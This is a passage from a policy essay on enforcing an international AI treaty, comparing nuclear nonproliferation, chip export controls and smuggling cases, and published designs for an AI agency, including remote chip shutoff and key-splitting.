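Governments have since looked for ways to discourage states from leaving the NPT. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left. The Council also encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back nuclear material and equipment from a buyer that leaves. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wanted the Council to decide in advance that a violator's nuclear plants would stay under safeguards even if it left the treaty. The Council has not done so, and many non-aligned states oppose new conditions on their treaty right to withdraw.

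Holding a state that leaves to account for earlier breaches would be fair, but it wouldn't have recovered the fuel rods. An AI treaty with the same three-month exit clause would have a similar problem. A large training run takes about three months, so a state could buy chips as a member in good standing, give notice, and have a forbidden model soon after the inspectors left.

Suppliers could lease chips instead of selling them. Russia does something similar at Iran's Bushehr power station, where it supplies the fuel and takes the spent fuel back. But a government that has just left a treaty is unlikely to return 20,000 chips. Leasing would work much better with chips that stop running without a current licence, but these aren't ready yet.

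### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering company that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment business. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan used both to build its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

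Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's network. A businessman in Dubai coordinated the work, and Swiss and German engineers helped. A factory in Malaysia machined aluminium parts, workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, and a company in South Africa built the piping. None of these suppliers made a complete centrifuge, and many of the parts could pass for ordinary industrial equipment. The network also gave Libya drawings of a bomb.

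IAEA inspectors did not uncover any of this because they were visiting declared nuclear sites, which did not include a Malaysian machine shop. American and British intelligence agencies had followed Khan for years and recruited at least one insider. In October 2003 they got the German owner of a cargo ship, the *BBC China*, to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes two months later, and its records helped the IAEA trace the other suppliers.

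Intelligence agencies are an imperfect substitute for inspectors because they may prefer to watch a smuggler rather than stop him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in the 1970s so that it could follow him. Khan later supplied nuclear technology to three governments.

The punishments were light. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest until 2009 and never let the IAEA question him. Few of his partners spent long in prison. The Malaysian manufacturer said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysia had no export law that would have stopped the shipment.

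### A law for every state, and searches at sea

The Security Council tried to close such gaps in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every state to outlaw private trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, guard the materials for them, and control exports and borders. The Council adopted the resolution under the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members, so it also applies to India, Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan held a Council seat at the time and voted in favour.

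A committee of Council members collects reports on what each state has done, but it can't penalise a state that does nothing. Two years later some governments had still not sent a first report, and the Council asked them again. Many countries did pass new laws, often slowly. Malaysia passed its export-control law, prompted by concern over centrifuge parts, in 2010. In July 2025 it used that law to require permits for American AI chips leaving the country.

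Officials also need the right to seize what they find. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a cargo ship, the *So San*, and found North Korean Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought the missiles and no law forbade the sale, so the ship was released. The following year the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. More than 100 governments have since promised under it to search suspicious cargo in their own ports and on ships that fly their flags. The initiative has no staff and creates no new right to board a foreign ship without its flag state's consent. Its results are hard to judge because governments rarely publicise seizures.

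An AI version of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 could require every state to make unregistered chip clusters a crime. The Council's five permanent members might be less likely to veto this than an inspectorate, because it would target private traders and leave the great powers' own projects alone. But customs officers would find the chips hard to spot. The forty servers that could be used to break MIRI's proposed training ban in three months weigh about five tonnes in total and would fit in one lorry.

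### A mining company with two regulators

The Metals Company, a Canadian business, wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the floor of the Pacific. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no country owns the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company mining there needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Nauru sponsors one of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, and Tonga sponsors another. Both subsidiaries hold exploration contracts, but the Authority has spent more than a decade negotiating the rules for commercial mining and hasn't finished.

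The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 American law lets the government license US citizens and companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the process. The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the US ocean agency, NOAA, merged the exploration and mining applications into one procedure on 21 January 2026. The company filed the next day for 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000. Part of that area overlaps with areas its subsidiaries hold under contract with the Authority. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences, and nine are reportedly in talks with the administration.

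The Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries had broken their contracts, and the subsidiaries took the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contested case to reach the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. On 18 July 2026 the chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process while the case continues. The Authority must give the subsidiaries enough information to answer the inquiry properly, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the council postponed the mining rules again that month and extended the disputed contract.

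So the company kept its place in the international system while asking the US government for permission to bypass it. NOAA found its application complete in May. Conservation groups sued in September. They complained in Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA had kept the relevant documents from the public. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 per cent that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

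Members of the convention still have some leverage. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. The company's mining ship belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, and the company has planned to process nodules in Japan. Both countries are members, and either could make the business much harder.

An AI developer could switch to another government's jurisdiction at least as easily as The Metals Company did. A fuel plant in Germany can't escape Euratom by opening an office abroad, but a developer can copy its model weights to another country in hours and rent chips there. The Metals Company went to the United States, where most of the leading AI developers already are, rather than to the sort of small country with lax rules that people who worry about this tend to imagine.

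### Trade bans that brought countries in

Shipping has an older version of the same problem. Owners register their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules at home. Since 1982 European port authorities have responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves, and they are no more lenient with ships from countries that haven't joined the safety treaties. They carry out about 17,000 inspections a year and detain roughly one ship in 25. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based.

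The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, has the best record of getting outside countries to join. It banned its members from trading in those gases with countries that had not joined. A country that made refrigerators for export risked losing its customers if it stayed out. Poorer members got extra time to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund that richer members paid into. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and every other UN member had joined by 2009.

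The trade ban worked partly because substitutes for the gases were becoming available, so countries gave up fairly little by joining. A country that joined a strict AI treaty would give up a technology that has no substitute. To persuade it to join, members would have to withhold something it badly needed or offer something very valuable.

### Who could withhold AI chips

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to deny to states outside the treaty. Belfield argues that this would need only five places to take part actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. TSMC makes most of the processors and ASML makes the machines that print them. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon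 makes the last uncompetitive. A country that lost its supply would fall behind over a few years.

Belfield would start with a register of who owns each chip, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the question and the answer each have to cover the distance, so:

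maximum distance in km = 200 × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a computer in Singapore within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. If somebody moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast answer can confirm that a chip is nearby.

### What smugglers have got through

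In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and these controls are the closest there has been to a test of supply denial. When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments put chip smuggling at a fairly low level. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) later estimated that about 140,000 chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

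Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were diverted to China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI compute. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have found roughly a quarter of the diverted chips, and cross-checks the result against what dealers in China appear to be selling. The range is so wide because the detection rate is largely a guess. Even the low estimate would be enough for nine simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting three months.

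The methods resemble Khan's. Front companies in Southeast Asia buy the servers, and false papers hide where they are going. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers there don't need to hide. In October 2026 the FBI arrested the owner of a small Californian technology company, who allegedly sent more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

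Some smugglers have also fooled inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an indictment over servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real ones had gone to China. If so, switching on a single server would have exposed the fraud. Prosecutors also allege that just before a US government inspection that December, a Taiwanese broker and others used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and swap them. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts. Inspectors who rely on a register of serial numbers therefore also need to check that each number belongs to the chip.

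Comparing senders' and receivers' records, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, can also catch some smuggling of servers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It also cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors are the equivalent of the IAEA's "material unaccounted for". As with uranium, such discrepancies don't prove where the goods went.

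In November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and stricter export controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for approved companies. Unlike Resolution 1540, which asks every state to police its traders but carries no penalty, the American rule has penalties, and the US government alone decides when to impose them.

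That government can also loosen the controls. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China on the day the Justice Department announced it had broken up a smuggling ring. A treaty that relied on supplier states would need to stop them from making such exceptions for trade deals.

### How soon China could do without imports

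Denying chips to a state outside the treaty works only while that state can't make its own. Chinese companies already had nearly 41 per cent of China's market for AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei, the largest of them, says it now outsells Nvidia there.

Its chips are much weaker, however. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but that Huawei's will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Memory is the main constraint. Much of Huawei's production has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it stockpiled or smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent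 of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI also thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced chip-printing machines until after 2030.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Needed for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |

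These figures suggest that the suppliers could keep China well behind in total computing power for most of the decade. But the suppliers could not stop it from training a large model. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 alone would be enough for 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Export controls may help one side stay ahead, but they can't enforce a ban on a country that has its own chip industry.

Nearly every other country lacks its own AI chip supplier, and for now China can't supply them with many chips. Huawei's Eric Xu admits that the company can't meet demand at home and sends only small quantities abroad, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Denying chips would therefore work best against countries that aren't close to the frontier anyway. Once Huawei has chips to spare, those countries will have a second supplier with its own reasons to sell to them.

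### Inspection as the price of chips

Belfield's proposal would let any state buy advanced chips if it passed inspection. The NPT similarly forbids members to export nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless that material goes under safeguards. Belfield argues that the proposal would also be fairer than the present American controls, because a country that lost access could earn it back. Supplier states that regulate their own developers would also have a reason to take part, because they won't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts them.

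Critics can reply that this is a cartel of the strong, in which the United States and four suppliers that are its allies or partners would decide who may have the most important technology of the age. Belfield accepts that people could object to such a divide, as they do to the NPT's, and that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

The critics have good grounds. The nuclear suppliers made an exception to their main rule for India because the United States wanted a closer relationship with it. The American chip rule of November 2026 exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company needs for the same chips.

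The suppliers could answer much of this by accepting the same inspections in their own data centres. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries cut their own production first and helped pay for everyone else's cuts. An AI agency could likewise guarantee its members chips, or time on shared computers, at a fair price. That would give poorer countries a reason to join besides fear of punishment.

The United States would be the hardest state to hold to such a bargain. In theory, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold chips, chipmaking machines and memory from it until it accepted inspection. But three of those four host American troops, Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML use light sources made in San Diego. Some draft treaties go further and contemplate military action against outsiders, but nobody could credibly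 threaten the United States with that.

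## Published designs for an AI agency, and who would control it

Researchers have published several designs for an AI agency since 2023. Two of the most detailed come from MIRI, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's *Summary* condensed in May 2026, would start with a council of only the United States and China.

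The other designs would require less of governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning large training runs and leaving the agency to later negotiations. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries. In December 2026, Robert Trager argued for an even lighter body in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Belfield's agency would monitor companies, and chip-making states would refuse to supply chips to countries that fell short.

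| Design | Authority | Detection | Finding of breach | Decision on a penalty | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | States that join | States report their own chips | States report suspects to the Security Council | Security Council | States |
| Trager and colleagues | Certified countries, through their own laws | National regulators watch companies, and the agency checks the regulators | Agency withholds certification | Trade bans written into members' laws | States |
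| Belfield | States that want chips | Agency audits, with inspections later | Agency | Supplier states stop selling chips | States, and perhaps locks on chips |
| MIRI's earlier draft | States that join, with force allowed against others | Agency inspectors | Majority of a 15-member council | The same majority, or any member state acting alone | States, by force if necessary |
| Scher and colleagues | States that join, with force allowed against others | Technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, spies | United States and China together | The two together, or any member state acting alone | States, and perhaps remote switch-off of chips |
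| Trager's essay | Countries, through their own laws | Reading laws, data from cloud companies and developers | Agency lists countries that fall short | Members restrict trade | States |

Governments carry out the penalty in all six designs. The only partial exceptions are the two that mention switching chips off remotely.

### Certifying countries

The agency proposed by Trager and colleagues would check whether each country regulates its AI developers to an agreed minimum standard. National regulators would oversee the companies, so no foreign inspector would have to enter a laboratory. Governments without enough experts could ask the agency to monitor companies for them. The system would not cover military AI.

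Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country would have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. This is the cleverest part of the plan because it makes punishment the default, whereas states normally have to organise themselves to punish a violator. The rule would be harder to maintain if a very large economy ignored it, since everyone else would then have to stop trading with that economy too. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because they can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car part.

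Trager's essay takes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as its main model. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether countries have proper laws and regulators to combat money laundering, but sends no inspectors into banks. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list, and banks that fear fines often stop doing business there. The FATF began with 16 members and now has 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

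An AI body on this model could forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks and require that people be able to stop an AI system that is developing its successor. Trager thinks that governments could set it up within months and that Beijing and Washington would probably join if their trading partners did. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also recommends finance over nuclear weapons as a model, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide, whereas governments built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites.

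Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing by the FATF cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. But the FATF's members decide by consensus, which protects countries that have allies among them. They suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not agree to list it despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

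Timing is a bigger problem, because grey-listed countries usually get a year or more to improve. That is acceptable for money laundering, where the harm builds up gradually, but an AI developer could finish several forbidden training runs in that time. Reading a country's laws also shows only that they exist, so the AI body would depend heavily on what cloud companies and developers chose or were required to tell it.

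### Denying chips, or relying on governments

Belfield's agency would be closer to the IAEA. It would begin by checking published documents and monitoring data centres remotely, and would try out inspections later. Belfield describes what the agency would check in much more detail than how its members would vote. He expects it to consist of American allies, without China, because of US-China rivalry, existing chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency would be much easier to found, but it could not inspect the world's second-largest AI industry.

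Miotti's proposed treaty would rely on governments at every step. They would report the locations of their large concentrations of chips, regulate their own developers and report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. Their only commitment on an agency would be to negotiate about one in good faith.

The treaty would require each government to rehearse stopping a training run in progress and withdrawing a dangerous model from use, and other drafters should copy this requirement. A government that had never practiced either might not know whom to call in an emergency.

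### How MIRI's treaty acquired a veto

In MIRI's earlier draft, the five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on the agency's council, and the treaty's members elect ten more states for two-year terms. Each of the fifteen has one vote and none has a veto, so eight of them could order an inspection in the United States and find it in breach.

Scher and colleagues abandoned this. Every member of their council must agree before it can act, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions. They argue that this design reflects who holds power in AI, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The design also gives each founder a say in the other's work. A medium-sized training run could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. Under the earlier draft, the developer could go ahead if the agency neither answered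 nor asked for more time within 30 days.

An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders a challenge inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council can then demand that a violator give up its chips. It can also call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

But the United States and China could each block inspections of data centres on their own territory. The voting rules don't make an accused member abstain, so either could also prevent a finding against itself. The earlier draft could condemn a great power, but the great powers would probably never have joined. The later draft has a better chance of attracting them because it can't condemn them. The same choice divided American and Soviet negotiators over the Baruch Plan.

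### Force without a vote

Article XII of both MIRI drafts lets a member state act without the council. If the state has credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, it may take what the drafts call Protective Actions. It may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

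The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and state what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise misuse, but under the November 2025 rules an attacker with a seat on the council could block that decision. Members promise in advance not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action.

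The legal basis is weak. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies to an "armed attack". Some governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but few would call a training run an attack. The Charter also overrides other treaties where they conflict, and states that never joined the AI treaty would not be bound by it.

Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments will act whatever the law says, and that explicit rules would deter developers and limit abuse. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites without any such clause. But a clause would also let an aggressor cite the treaty to justify an attack. It would probably not work between the two founders, because if American aircraft destroyed a data centre in China, Washington would not count on Beijing to keep its promise not to respond. In practice,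 strong states would use Article XII against weak ones.

### What a fully supranational agency would need

An agency that could punish a violator without asking a government would need its own source of income. The IAEA depends on contributions that its largest members pay late. From the 1950s, the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, taxed coal and steel companies at up to 1 per cent of the value of their production without asking governments each time.

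A similar levy on AI chips could be very small. If Nvidia sells 5.9 million AI chips in a year at an assumed average price of $30,000, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise about $177 million, roughly what the IAEA spends on safeguards. The agency could collect the levy at the factory if the host country's government allowed it.

The agency would also need its own employees. Some of UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq were still on foreign governments' payrolls, which damaged trust in all of them. Engineers who understand frontier models are expensive, so the agency would have to pay far more than international organisations usually do. States under inspection would have to give up any right to reject its inspectors.

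A court would have to be able to hear cases against states and companies without their consent, and national law would have to make its orders binding. In the United States, that would require an act of Congress. The appointment process would also have to prevent governments from paralysing the court by blocking the appointment of judges, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

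Finally, the agency would need a way to make a defiant state stop. The UN Charter provides for states to place troops at the Security Council's disposal. The five permanent members tried to agree on the details in 1947 and failed, and no state has ever signed an agreement to provide troops. An AI agency will not get an army that could defeat the United States or China.

Control of the chips is more plausible. Belfield describes a small extra processor on each AI chip that checks for a current certificate, signed with a secret key. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops. The agency would hold the key and could stop signing certificates for a violator without sending anyone to the site.

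Short licences would make a forbidden training run much harder. Suppose a run takes three months on 32,000 chips, and a government breaks with the agency on the day its licences renew. With 30-day licences, it would have to finish the run in a third of the time, which would take about 96,000 chips. With seven-day licences, it would need more than 400,000. But with seven-day licences, a week-long fault in the agency's computers could also shut down compliant data centres.

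Scher and colleagues list several versions of this idea. Their draft treaty allows for chips that the council could disable remotely, though each founder could veto disabling its own. Outside the draft, they suggest that the two countries could fit each other's data centres with switches that let either side permanently shut down the other's. This would remove the veto, but it would also let each government cripple part of the other's economy at the start of a war, and a hacker who stole the codes could do the same in peacetime. They also suggest moving important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the treaty.

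All of this assumes locks that can withstand a government with the chip in its own laboratory, and nobody has built those yet. It also assumes that every large state gets its chips from factories that install the locks, which China's own chipmakers might not do.

Governments could instead give an international body a monopoly on advanced AI, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed for nuclear energy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think this would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to know whether a monopoly would be more feasible than inspections or a ban on spreading the technology.

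### Two governments making rules for everyone

The more an agency can do, the more it matters who controls it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the two founders can amend the treaty for every member by agreeing with each other. Other states may suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years. A state that dislikes a change can leave after 12 months, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them unusable. Even after leaving, it would remain exposed to Article XII.

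A country such as India or France would put its AI industry under the control of two foreign governments. In the earlier draft, any member could block an amendment by objecting, which protects small states but might make the treaty impossible to update.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone has a rule between these extremes. If members can't reach a consensus on tighter limits for chemicals it already controls, they can adopt the limits by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can outvote the other. An AI agency could likewise require separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them. Trager and colleagues propose something similar for the board, which would include representatives of both groups, technical experts and civil society.

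Rival agencies are also possible. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) presents a statement by G20 ministers on 2 September as the start of an American response to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, founded less than seven weeks earlier. China's representatives joined the statement, so the two sides aren't completely split. But if each bloc certified its own members, a developer that failed one agency's test could seek approval from a more lenient one.

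### Companies and their former employees

AI companies know far more about frontier models than any government, so they are bound to influence the rules. In June and July 2026, the heads of the three leading American developers published separate proposals that together amount to a system of governance, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory outside testing of large models, with fines and a legal power to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

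Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacks a letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development. The article objects that the signatories would probably staff the committee and have wide discretion over everyone else's work. This is a reasonable worry, because few other people have the expertise. Its claim that nobody could verify a deal with China is less convincing, because it overlooks the possibility of counting chips.

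Companies that ask governments to restrain them are unusual candidates for capturing a regulator, but they could still benefit from the rules. A limit that kept companies in their current positions would favor the leading firms. Those firms could also write technical standards that only they could afford to meet.

This has happened at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), one of the models Trager and colleagues use for their agency. InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that nearly a third of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. An AI agency could ban business representatives from delegations, publish its staff's financial interests and make inspectors wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected. Funding the agency through a levy set by treaty would also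 be safer than relying on money that companies could threaten to withdraw.

### Keeping secrets from the other inspectors

Inspectors from a rival country might copy a company's methods or learn what its military customers are doing. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors could look at training data only under supervision, what they saw would be logged, and they could not take storage devices out of the building. Sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

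The same draft then removes much of this protection by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The founders want this so that each can check the evidence for itself. A Japanese or French company would in effect be reporting to the governments of its two strongest competitors. Under the earlier draft, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, which is a better rule for everyone except the founders.

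Mixed inspection teams can help two rivals trust each other. Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency that works alongside the IAEA. Each side knows it could lose its access if it abuses it. The MIRI drafts also let both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection approve the team, so the inspected state could delay the inspection by rejecting proposed inspectors.

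Inspectors can sometimes check a declaration without seeing the secret information behind it. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure a sealed container of weapons plutonium and show only a green or a red light. An AI version could rerun part of a declared training run inside a sealed computer and report only whether the results matched. Both sides would have to trust the computer, so each would want to help build it and take apart a spare copy.

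The United States would probably accept only limited outside inspection on its own soil. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. It also forbade inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A similar law for AI could let the president keep inspectors out of sites in California, even if a treaty gave them full rights to inspect.

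### From counting chips to watching people

Both MIRI drafts provide for registering chips, interviewing AI researchers and tracking where they work. The chip register would contain little information about private individuals, but a government could use the records on researchers to stop critics from travelling or to pressure scientists who wanted to emigrate.

The surveillance could also expand. Scher and colleagues propose restricting training because checking what people do with finished models would be more intrusive. They accept that such checks would become necessary if those models were dangerous in use or could automate much of AI research. Models may be close to that point, so an inspectorate might soon ask to see what data centres are computing for their customers, including private conversations.

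The usual remedy is a narrow mandate. A treaty could let the agency see how much computing a customer uses but not what the customer writes, and require a judge's permission for anything further. These limits need to be actively defended, because governments can misuse even an agency set up for good purposes. Some governments have cited the FATF's rules on terrorist financing to justify restrictions on charities and political opponents. The FATF rewrote its rule on non-profit organisations in 2023 to discourage this.

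### Kadi and the frozen bank accounts

In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to Osama bin Laden. UN members had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody had convicted Kadi of anything, shown him the evidence or given him a hearing.

Kadi sued in the EU's courts. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council required. In September 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that EU laws must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision. It annulled the freeze as far as it concerned Kadi, but left it in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

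The European Commission sent Kadi a brief summary of the reasons for listing him and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012, and the Court of Justice rejected the last appeals in his case in July 2013, almost 12 years after the listing.

Pressure from cases like Kadi's also changed the UN's procedure. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people who want to be removed from the list. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the name comes off after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the Council.

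The Court of Justice could protect Kadi only because the Security Council needed the EU to freeze his money. The court had no power over the UN list, but it could strike down the EU regulation that implemented it. An AI agency that switched off chips remotely would not need a national law or official, so a national court might have nothing to annul. Remote shutoff would make the agency effective but would also remove this check, so the treaty would have to create its own court.

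That court would have to work much faster than the courts in Kadi's case. Wrongly closing a data centre could bankrupt its owner within months, and a forbidden training run could finish in the same time. Euratom's rule that a judge decides on disputed access within three days is a better model. The agency could act at once in an emergency, seek a judge's approval within days and pay compensation if a full hearing later found it had been wrong.

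### Power that nobody could take back

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty contains tools a dictator would like, such as central control of AI hardware and tracking of researchers. But they consider the present course more dangerous, because a private company, perhaps with a government partner, may build superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They argue that halting development would prevent this and give societies time to prepare. They add that governments already carry out surveillance, control exports and inspect nuclear plants, and that shared control, narrow powers and openness would limit abuse.

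Critics can answer that this compares a certain concentration of power with a speculative one. If superintelligence is far off, the world would accept the controls for little benefit. One of the two governments in charge would also be a one-party state. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could make tyranny permanent, because dictatorships have tended to weaken when their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries abroad. A global system of AI control would leave fewer countries outside it for comparison.

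MIRI has the stronger argument as long as the agency can only stop things. A tyrant would find the power to block a training run much less useful than a superintelligent system, and the council could use that power only if two rival governments agreed. They might well agree to hold back a third country's AI industry, but that would not come close to giving them control of the world.

An agency would have more power if it also built AI. Scher and colleagues mention an internationally monitored development project as a possible condition for lifting the ban. Miotti's agency would research very powerful systems and also decide when the world could safely build them. An organisation with the only legal superintelligence project and the right to close all others would have the kind of power MIRI warns about. A treaty could reduce the danger by assigning development and enforcement to separate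 bodies with different staff and directors.

Splitting a key among several people would guard against a rogue director. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret number so that any two people can recover it but one alone learns nothing. The secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so it takes two people to identify the right line. More complicated curves can require three people, or ten. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, protects its master key with a related method, and at least three of seven trusted outsiders must take part before anyone can use it. In February 2020 they had to wait several days for a locksmith to drill open a jammed safe.

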